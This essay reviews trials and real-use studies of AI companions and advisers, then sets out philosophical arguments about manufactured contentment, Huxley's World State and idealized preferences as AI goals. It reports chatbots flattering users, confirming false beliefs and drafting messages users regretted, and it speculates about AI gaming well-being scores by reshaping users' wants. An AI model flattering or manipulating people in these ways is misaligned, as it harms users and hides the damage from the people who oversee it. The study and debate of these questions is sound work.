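Kirk and colleagues also grouped people by how much their liking and wanting of the chatbot changed. The largest group, 45%, came to both like and want it more, which is how people respond to most things they enjoy. But 23% wanted it more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. When warmth was combined with conversations about personal and emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11 people.

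This pattern falls far short of addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, and it happened with every version. People who intend to seek companionship may also not act on that intention. But the trial gives little sign of contentment, because a month of warm conversations increased people's demand for AI companionship without improving their health on any of the scales.

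### How people feel after weeks of use

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people used text or voice and what kind of conversation they had. Neither made a significant difference to outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely. Everyone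 used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using one was better than not using one.

Two later trials found harm. In one, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks or use no AI. People given a flattering chatbot felt good after each session and felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. By the end, they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people given a neutral chatbot, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. People with the flattering chatbot did not spend less time with other people.

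The likely reason is that their standard of comparison had changed. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, but for those who used the flattering one the gap was only 0.13. The smaller the gap, the less satisfied people were with their social lives. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI led people to expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them. This is a kind of preference shaping, but the flattering chatbot seems to have raised what people expected from their friends, whereas the World State in the novel lowers people's wants to match what it supplies.

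In the largest trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose in the AI group, and life satisfaction fell. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that those assigned to AI found their conversations pleasant but ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family.

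This trial provides the clearest case of approval and well-being moving in opposite directions. But with 12,000 people, it can detect changes too small for anyone to notice in their own life. Many participants might also not have chosen to have the conversations they were asked to have, and people who seek out a chatbot may get more from it.

### Trials that found benefits

Some experiments have found that AI companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that they reduce momentary loneliness. The effect holds "at least at the time scales of a day and a week", according to a passage quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal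 or using a task-based assistant did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The review attributes the relief to the sense of being heard.

The same review cites a six-week study in which college students who got an app designed to support well-being improved in both emotional and general well-being, compared with students who did not get it. The study lasted at least as long as any of the trials that found no benefit, so duration alone can't explain the difference. The app's purpose may be part of the reason. Kirk and colleagues were testing the effects of warmth and Ibrahim and colleagues were testing the effects of flattery, and neither group had designed a chatbot to improve people's lives.

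Two other reports are encouraging. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes research which found that talking to Replika, a popular app marketed as a friend who always listens, can make people less lonely. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. She quotes a bioethicist who says that this can't replace the richness of relationships but has some value.

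The benefits depend largely on what the AI replaces. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students, who each day texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The review of companions objects that the students paired with a person had met them briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, both of which would have put the chatbot at a disadvantage.

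The evidence beyond six weeks is mostly observational. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation, but did not significantly predict scores on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on that broader measure went on to use chatbots more. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who looked to AI companions for emotional support. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Replika result, and it doesn't establish whether the companions did any harm, since unhappy people have more reason to look for support.

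### When people act on what an AI told them

Regret is harder to study in a trial, because researchers can't set people up to make bad decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in real use instead. The team, which includes researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated each one for its potential to disempower the user by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

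Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Claude seldom invented falsehoods. More often, a user sought confirmation of a belief, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer.

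Fewer conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief. One group of about 50 users came to believe in things such as coordinated surveillance or hidden romantic feelings, and appeared to act on these beliefs by ending relationships, cancelling subscriptions or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or friends. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

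In another 0.018% of conversations, users had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Typically they had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it immediately. Some said "It wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition.

Sharma and colleagues then checked how users had rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average for conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which the user had adopted a false belief. It was much lower for conversations in which users had acted against their values, partly because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret.

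Only some users rate conversations, and nobody knows what those users would have thought of a different answer. Still, the ratings suggest that users give a thumbs-down when they notice harm, but not when they believe the falsehood that is harming them. The deceived users were influenced, approved of it and did not want it undone, which makes them more like Huxley's citizens than anyone in the trials was. They were not content, though, since many believed that someone was persecuting them.

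The scoring models that developers use in training may not correct for this. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest changed the rate of such replies little, which suggests that the model did not favour them as users appeared to, but did not reliably select against them.

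### The comparison with social media

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The typical user asked for about $100 to do so. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news, and reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the payments ended, they still used Facebook less than the people who had stayed.

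People therefore asked for a substantial sum to give up something that was making them, on average, slightly less happy. Their later behaviour suggests that part of the earlier demand was habit. This trial is a better test of whether regular users are content than the chatbot trials, because it took a product away from people who had chosen it. The chatbot trials mostly gave people an AI they hadn't asked for.

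Another experiment compared what people click on with what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about posts from the platform's engagement-based ranking and from a chronological feed. The ranking showed more posts that were angry or hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the ranking's political posts to those in the chronological feed. When the researchers instead ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the anger and hostility fell, but users may also have seen fewer posts from their political opponents.

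Asking people what they wanted revealed dissatisfaction that their clicks did not show, because these users could still tell that they disliked what they were getting. Someone whose stated preferences had already shifted to match the feed would have rated it well.

### Discontent as a warning

The people in these studies are more like someone who keeps checking a phone without enjoying it than like a citizen on soma. This is bad for them, but unlike the contentment of Huxley's citizens, it is evidence that something is wrong. Developers can find that evidence in surveys and trials, regulators can ask for it, and users can act on it by leaving.

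This warning is weaker than it sounds, however. Nobody in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues could have noticed that their satisfaction with other people was 0.19 points lower than it would have been with a different chatbot. The French participants who became lonelier had been enjoying their conversations. In both cases, researchers found the harm only by comparing randomly assigned groups, and a company that looks only at ratings would see a popular product. Someone has to run the comparison and be willing to act on the result. It will also be harder to find people to compare with if almost everyone comes to use AI for company and advice.

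More capable systems might remove the warning altogether. A chatbot trained on ratings isn't rewarded for making its users less lonely. If developers instead trained it on the well-being users reported over months, a natural response to the trials above, it would be rewarded for raising those reports. It could do this by helping people find friends or by getting them to expect less from friendship. The two could look the same on a questionnaire, so better measurement of satisfaction would not solve the problem.

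The evidence only partly supports this worry. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment and appeal peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. People also tired of the warm versions over the month and came to like the cold ones better. Using ratings from the twentieth conversation instead of the first would therefore have improved the product, because the developer would have had less reason to build a flatterer.

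But a system that was better at finding the right level would avoid being too warm. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already moderately relationship-seeking, a little below the level that produced the most attachment, and that models had been becoming more so each year. An AI can also raise reported well-being over several weeks, as the app for students did. There is no reason to think it did so by lowering their standards, but the scores alone couldn't rule that out.

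### What a few weeks cannot show

A Huxleyan outcome has to last, and none of the randomized trials ran for more than about six weeks. They mostly measured moods, intentions and satisfaction, which can change while a person's deeper values stay the same. For example, someone can be lonely for a month and still want close friends. The fall in social satisfaction may depend on people still caring about friendship, since those who had stopped caring would have had less reason to be dissatisfied.

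Repeated use may change more than mood. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of conversations with the warm chatbots raised participants' belief that AI systems in general are conscious by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. But this was a change in belief about AI, measured at the end of the month, and it may have faded once the conversations stopped.

Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in their main sample in which a user had clearly come to make value judgements that were not their own, but they warn against taking this as reassurance. Their method could detect such a change only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation, and people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before noticing. The method was therefore least able to detect the kind of change most like Huxley's conditioning.

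To find it, researchers would need to record what people value before they start using an AI, follow them for years alongside similar people who use it less, and see what happens when they stop. If people's old wants came back after a few months without the AI, the change was probably a habit, as it seems to have been for many Facebook users. If the new wants stayed, it would be harder to tell what had happened, because people's values change over several years anyway. Someone who has come to prefer evenings with a chatbot to evenings with friends may have been manipulated or may have realized that they never liked those friends much.

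## What could be wrong with produced contentment

Most people in the trials of AI companions ended up no happier. Suppose a better system did make people happier. Ruth, an invented example, plays the viola in an amateur quartet, has three close friends and is writing a history of her village. Over five years, her AI companion changes her tastes until she wants only its conversation and the dramas it writes for her. It never lies to her, she can leave whenever she likes, and her old friends find other company. Ruth ends up happier than she has ever been, wants nothing she doesn't have, and will stay that way. When she learns how the companion changed her tastes, she doesn't mind.

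Ruth's case has none of the castes, damaged embryos or riot police that make Huxley's society easy to condemn. Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong needs a premise to explain why. The premise could concern Ruth's *well-being*, meaning how good her life is for her. Perhaps happiness is not the only thing that is good for a person, or getting what one wants is not enough, or satisfying wants that somebody else produced doesn't count. Alternatively, the AI may have wronged Ruth even if it did her good, which depends on what autonomy requires.

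### Three theories of well-being

According to *hedonism*, only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad in itself. Under the *desire theory*, a life goes well to the extent that the person's wants are actually fulfilled, whatever the person feels or believes. According to the *objective list theory*, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, gives knowledge, friendship and achievement as examples.

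Hedonism implies that the companion did Ruth good, because she feels better. The simplest desire theory has the same implication, because she used to have frustrated wants and now has none. On the objective list theory, her loss of three friendships and a book is bad for her. But pleasure may also be on the list, so the change could still be good for her overall if she gained enough pleasure.

A developer who gives an AI the goal of making people happy or fulfilling their preferences has, in effect, adopted one of the first two theories. Neither theory would give the developer any reason to regret what happened to Ruth.

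### The experience machine and its critics

The best-known argument against hedonism is Nozick's (1974) thought experiment *The Experience Machine*, which imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. If only feelings mattered, a lifetime in the tank would be the best life available, but most readers feel that it wouldn't be. Nozick suggests that people want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody built for them.

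In a later version, Nozick adds that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone wants it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, argues that the example is therefore a problem for the desire theory too. Someone who sincerely wanted to plug in would get what they wanted but would still seem to be missing something. Ruth is like this person because she doesn't want the things she has lost.

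Experiments have since raised doubts about whether people's reaction to the machine shows what they value. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that the reaction reflected *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He told students that they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had been in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, then changed Boris's case so that both lives would be equally happy.

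| Study | Choice | Share who chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in a machine, or leave for a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in a machine, or leave for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Weijers | For Boris, with more enjoyment in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland | For Boris, with equal happiness either way | 10% |

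The prison result is weak evidence of status quo bias, because the machine is better than a prison on almost any theory of well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the 13% who chose reality in that version as evidence of the bias, without mentioning the prison. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But each of De Brigard's groups had only about 24 people, and leaving the machine also meant losing everyone they knew. Weijers's *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) describes the philosopher Basil Smith's reply that holding on to people and places one values is rational and shouldn't count as a bias.

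Weijers's figures also suggest that status quo bias is only part of the explanation. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in Boris's case than in Nozick's original. About 12 of those points came from Boris's life already being split between the machine and reality. Another 12 came from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, which might also weaken the bias, and the remaining 16 came from other changes to the story.

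Rowland's explanation for the remaining support for the machine is that people may think reality is good for a person and still think a large amount of pleasure is worth more. They would then choose the machine for Boris when it is much more enjoyable, and reality when the two lives are equally enjoyable, which is what the participants did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. But Rowland also asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference.

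Weijers (2019) asked 140 Americans whether they themselves should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said yes. When he asked another 101 to suppose that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% said yes, even though they would meet only simulated versions of those people. Many participants seem to have valued staying in reality in large part because of the people in it.

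De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still favours the explanation from bias, and notes that some users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. But together, the experiments suggest that most people care about more than pleasure but will give up a lot for enough of it. This counts against hedonism only if people's reactions are a guide to what is good for them.

### How Huxley's citizens differ from people in the machine

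Nozick's machine gives people a false world that matches the wants they already have, whereas the World State changes its citizens' wants to suit the real world. They really do their jobs and play their country sports, with real companions, so two of Nozick's three reasons for refusing the machine lose most of their force against Huxley's society. The philosopher Fred Feldman has proposed a form of hedonism in which pleasure counts for less when it depends on a falsehood. Ruth's happiness would lose little value on this view too, because she knows that the dramas are fiction and that her companion is an AI.

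Soma is closer to a variant by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, who replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the choice is then between pleasure and feelings that suit one's situation. For example, a person on the pill could feel cheerful at a funeral while knowing who had died.

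Nozick's remaining reason, that people want to be a certain sort of person, applies more directly to Ruth. He also imagines a *transformation machine*, which turns people into whatever sort of person they want to be. Ruth's companion transformed her too, but she didn't choose the result beforehand.

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two sets of wants, but status quo bias could distort that choice too. Readers who value friendship and music will side with the old Ruth. If they learned that an AI had given them those tastes ten years ago in place of others, many would probably not want it to change them back.

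### Amending the desire theory

*The Desire Machine* reverses Nozick's example. Minor brain surgery makes a person want everything that happens, and she goes back to her ordinary life. All her desires are now satisfied, so on the simple desire theory she is as well off as anyone could be. She also enjoys everything that happens, so hedonists should recommend the surgery too. But she has no reason to change anything and sinks into lethargy. Huxley's citizens are livelier, because the State needs their labour and fits their wants only to what it can supply.

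The paper traces the problem to an ordinary question about how people should judge changes in their own wants. If they judge by their old wants, nearly every change looks like a mistake, including a child's giving up the dream of being an astronaut. If they judge by their new wants, they should acquire whichever wants are easiest to satisfy, which are those the world already satisfies. Carroll and colleagues faced the same dilemma in choosing between a person's initial and final evaluations.

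One possible solution is to require coherence. On this view, a change is rational if it makes a person's wants fit together better, and coming to want everything that happens doesn't qualify because it breaks too sharply with the past. *The Desire Machine* replies that an adult's wants are not a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, and that someone who wants nothing at all is perfectly coherent. The rule also still implies that a person's life is better after the surgery, even though she shouldn't have it. It would hardly protect Ruth, because a patient companion could lead her from the quartet to the dramas in small steps that each suited what she already liked.

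Another response is to deny that people benefit from gaining new wants that are then satisfied. Dietz takes up a slogan from the political philosopher Brian Barry, who would be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Dietz calls this view *reactive* and the opposing view, that new satisfied wants do benefit people, *proactive*. An example of Parfit's supports the reactive view. Someone injects a woman with a drag that makes her wake up every morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy at once. Few people think the injection has improved her life, although it has given her thousands of satisfied desires.

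The reactive view has some awkward consequences. Introducing a friend to a hobby that she comes to love would not, in itself, benefit her. Dying young would be no loss to a carefree teenager who had no particular wishes about later life. The view is also hard to apply after someone's desires have changed. Dietz imagines somebody hypnotizing a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval poem. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, she now wants the book, and giving it to her seems to benefit her.

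If so, Ruth's companion benefits her every evening, whatever one thinks of how it produced the want. A rival company that played no part in changing her would have a good reason to offer her the same dramas. On the reactive view, one can object to an AI changing people's wants, but a regulator who arrives after the change has no reason to stop the AI from supplying what they now want.

Other amendments limit which wants count. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, separates being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to pursue it. That would exclude the urges of the people who keep checking their phones without enjoying it, but Ruth is genuinely attracted to the dramas. Heathwood also argues, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, that artificially aroused desires either aren't defective or are defective in a way the theory can accommodate.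 For example, a desire might be bad for someone because satisfying it frustrates her other desires. Ruth has no conflicting desires left, so a defender of the simple theory would probably have to accept that she is better off.

*The Desire Machine* proposes giving more weight to *fitting* desires, those whose objects are worth wanting. Well-being is then the sum of a person's satisfied desires, each weighted by how fitting it is. In the earlier example, an AI with a budget of 100 units could either grant five of a person's ten wishes or give the person sixteen trivial wishes and grant those. If the original wishes have a weight of 1 and the trivial ones a weight of 0.1, the scores are 5 and 1.6, so the AI should grant the five original wishes.

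This amendment gives up the idea that people's wants alone determine what is good for them. The paper accepts this drawback but reduces it by letting what is fitting vary with the individual. For example, it is fitting for a dog to want dog food, but not for its owner. This creates a difficulty with Huxley's lower castes, because the State changes the individuals as well as their wants. If an Epsilon's damaged brain makes simple work and simple games fitting for him, his life could count as good by this standard, and an objector would have to appeal to what he could have been.

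According to *hybrid theories*, something is good for a person only if it is objectively valuable and the person wants it. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* explains that these theories are appealing because they don't imply that people benefit from getting worthless things they want, or from having valuable things they don't care about. The second condition causes a problem in Ruth's case, because if friendship is good for her only while she wants it, she loses nothing by being without it once the AI has removed that desire.

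### Adaptive preferences

Wants can also adjust to circumstances without anyone engineering the change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster started from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such a preference *adaptive*. He distinguished this unconscious adjustment from the deliberate effort of someone who accepts a limit and tries to want something else. He was criticising the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the society's own limits have shaped those wants, satisfying them is weak evidence that the society is good.

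The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about poverty. People who have no hope of a better life may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of happiness or fulfilled desire can make severe deprivation look mild. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows said they were in poor or indifferent health. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had learned to expect little. He proposed measuring people's *capabilities* instead, meaning what they are able to do and be.

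In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum developed this into a list of central capabilities, which includes health, bodily integrity, friendship and play. One of the women she describes, Vasanti, stayed for years with a violent husband and seems to have seen the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum thinks a just society owes women like Vasanti the opportunity for everything on the list, whether or not they ask for it. They are free to decline any of it once they really have the choice.

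An Epsilon clearly lacks capabilities that he could have had, but Ruth is a harder case. She can still telephone her friends, play the viola and finish her book. If capabilities are simply open options, she has lost almost nothing. Nussbaum also lists the capability to reflect critically on how to live, which an AI companion might weaken, but it need not have done so in Ruth's case. Ruth's preference isn't clearly adaptive in Elster's sense either, because the AI, rather than any limit on her options, changed what she wanted.

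A general objection is that everyone forms preferences under constraint. Nobody in the twelfth century wanted to be an airline pilot, and most people come to like the food, music and work available where they grow up. If adjusting to limits disqualified a preference, few preferences would count. Discounting other people's preferences on this ground can also be insulting. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes considers disabled people who say they value their lives as they are. Treating what they say as mere adaptation lets others dismiss the testimony of the people who know those lives best, often only because they assume disability must be bad.

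Barnes's objection is strong against anyone who calls a preference adaptive just because it seems strange. It is weaker when there is separate evidence about how the preference arose, or about harm the person would recognize, such as untreated illness. An AI company's records might provide that evidence in Ruth's case. Critics could then object to what the company did without telling Ruth that her happiness is false. They would still need to explain why a change she doesn't regret was bad for her.

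### What a fully content life might lack

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock arguing that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that the pills might be more fun but said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He also says he wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room if nobody ever saw and enjoyed them.

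His other candidate is freedom. Suppose two futures contain the same lives and the same feelings, but in one a hidden puppet master arranged everything. Yudkowsky would rank that future lower even if its inhabitants never found out. This objection is close to what many people find disturbing about Ruth's case, and it applies however much she enjoys the result. But he presents freedom as something he values and doesn't try to persuade people who don't value it.

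In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers what would be missing from a world in which nothing had gone wrong. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort and human nature has become malleable. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that even exercise and study would have no practical point, because tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept and an AI could edit new skills directly into their brains.

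Some theories of meaning require a person to produce something of value, and Bostrom accepts that these lives would fall short by that standard. He replies that the lives might be rich enough in beauty and pleasure to make up for any lack of meaning, and that AI could set challenges to give people what he calls *artificial purpose*. He adds that people might also find meaning in loving and appreciating what is good without producing it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh rich experience against missing meaning, which we would need to know to judge whether one makes up for the other.

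*Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents much of the argument as a series of increasingly strict rules against cheating. Someone who rejects direct brain stimulation can appreciate great art instead. If that seems too passive, there are sports and games. Someone who insists on making a difference can climb Everest because another person has pledged to be sad otherwise. The review calls the pledge gimmicky, and doubts that sport would stay exciting once a computer could predict each athlete's results from their genes and training.

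One of Bostrom's suggestions resembles the World State's method. He proposes that if people ever ran out of interesting art, they could fit their wants to the supply by slightly changing their own standards of interest and noticing finer differences. They would differ from Ruth mainly in knowing about the change and having chosen it. Apart from that, her evenings of drama might pass the rule about appreciating art, depending on how good the dramas were.

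### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can answer that all these objections describe only the critic's feelings. The critic is sad about Ruth's lost friendships, but Ruth isn't. Bramble explains that this position is attractive because something that never affects a person's experience doesn't seem to touch her in the way a harm must. A hedonist can add that restoring Ruth's old wants would also bring back her loneliness and her worry about the unfinished book, making her suffer so that somebody else could approve of her life.

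A hedonist does not have to defend the World State's electric shocks or its limits on invention, because both are bad by the hedonist's own standard. Without them, the hedonist says, the citizens would have excellent lives, and readers who still objected would only be showing that they dislike the citizens' tastes.

A hedonist can explain why people dislike produced contentment. Bramble reports the philosopher Roger Crisp's suggestion that early humans who cared about honesty and real accomplishment were harder to deceive and won more esteem and food. Their descendants would feel that these things matter in themselves, even if they don't. Bramble responds that anyone who rejects intuitions because of their origins must say which ones we can still trust. This is a serious problem for the hedonist, because evolution also explains why people care about pleasure and pain.

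The hedonist can answer that people in severe pain don't need a theory to know that it is bad. This shows that feelings matter, but it doesn't show that nothing else does, and the hedonist needs that stronger claim to count Ruth's case as a success. Someone who already had the old Ruth's friendships and ambitions could reasonably refuse to become the new Ruth, even after hearing how happy she would be. The hedonist's argument is stronger for people who grow up with such an AI and never have other wants, because no earlier self loses anything. Critics would then have to argue that some things are good for people who never want them.

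### Whether it would be better than extinction

Some people who dislike Huxley's society still think it would be much better than human extinction, a view expressed in the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *Better a Brave New World than a dead one*. Hedonists and proactive desire theorists can easily agree, because the citizens have a great deal of pleasure and many fulfilled wants. On an objective list theory, their lives could also be worth living if pleasure, work and companionship outweighed what the State took from them.

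Accepting this ranking means conceding that contented lives have some value even when somebody has manufactured the contentment, but it doesn't mean that contentment is all that matters. Nozick says he is asking whether the machine would offer the best life, not whether it would be better than torture. Rowland likewise argues that a person whose real life is nothing but misery could sensibly choose the machine and still think that reality is valuable.

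The ranking also doesn't settle what risks would be worth taking to avoid a Huxleyan outcome. Suppose someone values extinction at 0, a really good future at 100 and permanent contentment of Huxley's kind at 30. They should prefer the contented world to a gamble with a 25% chance of the good future and a 75% chance of extinction, because the gamble is worth only 25. If the chance of the good future rises to 40%, they should take the gamble. Someone who values the contented world at 5 also ranks it above extinction, but should take either gamble. There is no agreed way to set these numbers.

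Some people reject produced contentment because they think creating a new want and then satisfying it has no value. If they extend that view to new people, as the comparison with population ethics suggests, the satisfied wants of future generations give them no reason to prefer a contented world to an empty one. They could still appeal to the wishes of people alive now, many of whom want humanity to continue. But most of those people would also want their descendants to be free and curious, so Huxley's world would disappoint them.

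The ranking compares outcomes, so it doesn't mean contentment is a safe target for an AI. A system with that target might cause extinction by replacing people with beings that are easier to please.

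## Idealized preferences as a goal for AI

An AI that simply did what Ruth wants would keep writing dramas for her, because her companion has left her wanting nothing else. The proposal to serve idealized preferences would instead have the AI work out what she would want if she knew more, reasoned better and had time to reflect, and act on that. Someone who asks for a drink without knowing it is poisoned doesn't really want it, and perhaps Ruth doesn't really want the dramas. That depends on how knowledge and reflection would affect a taste that someone else produced in her.

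### An adviser who knows everything about you

The philosopher Peter Railton gave the idea its best-known form in "Moral Realism" (1986), as an account of what is good for a person. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines giving a man, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and a faultless ability to choose means to his ends. Railton calls the improved man A+ and holds that what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position.

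Railton bases his account on what A+ would advise for A, rather than on what A+ wants for himself. A+ already knows everything and has no use for lessons, so an account based on his own wants would wrongly imply that lessons are no good to A.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, rejects the account but explains what Railton wanted it to achieve. Railton meant a person's "objective interests", the desires A+ would recommend, to depend on natural facts and not on anyone's opinion. This is attractive for AI because a person could be wrong about such interests and a machine could in principle discover them. But Railton perfects only A's knowledge and his choice of means, so A's ends change only if knowledge happens to change them.

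### Why Muehlhauser and Helm recommend it

Muehlhauser and Helm arrived at idealized preferences by ruling out the alternatives. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them exactly as stated throughout the universe. If the principle is to maximize pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel it. If the principle is to minimize human suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. If the principle is to satisfy desires, the most effective method may be to rewire people so that they want different things.

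Asking people what they want isn't reliable either. In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they had chosen it. For example, a man who had chosen a solemn woman might praise the smile of the woman he had rejected.

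People have desires about their desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Ryan has stopped desiring his wife since a brain injury but wishes he still did. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that an AI could use such wishes to work out which wants a person would keep. Reflection, they say, might resolve contradictions in what people want that would otherwise give an AI a reason to change them. It might also allow moral progress to continue after someone has given the AI its goal. They leave open which method to use for extrapolating people's values and how far those values would converge.

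### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) introduced the AI version of the proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is for B. An AI that served humanity's volition would model people's minds and estimate what they would want after four kinds of change.

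| Change | What it corrects | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Factual mistakes | Fred asks for the wrong box |
| Thinking faster | Poor reasoning | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler way after another week's thought |
| Being more the people they wish they were | Desires that people disown | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing |
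| Having grown up further together | The effects of reflecting alone | Extrapolating someone in isolation would show how they would develop in a padded cell |

The AI acts only where the results show *coherence*, meaning strong agreement among many people without strong opposition from others. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

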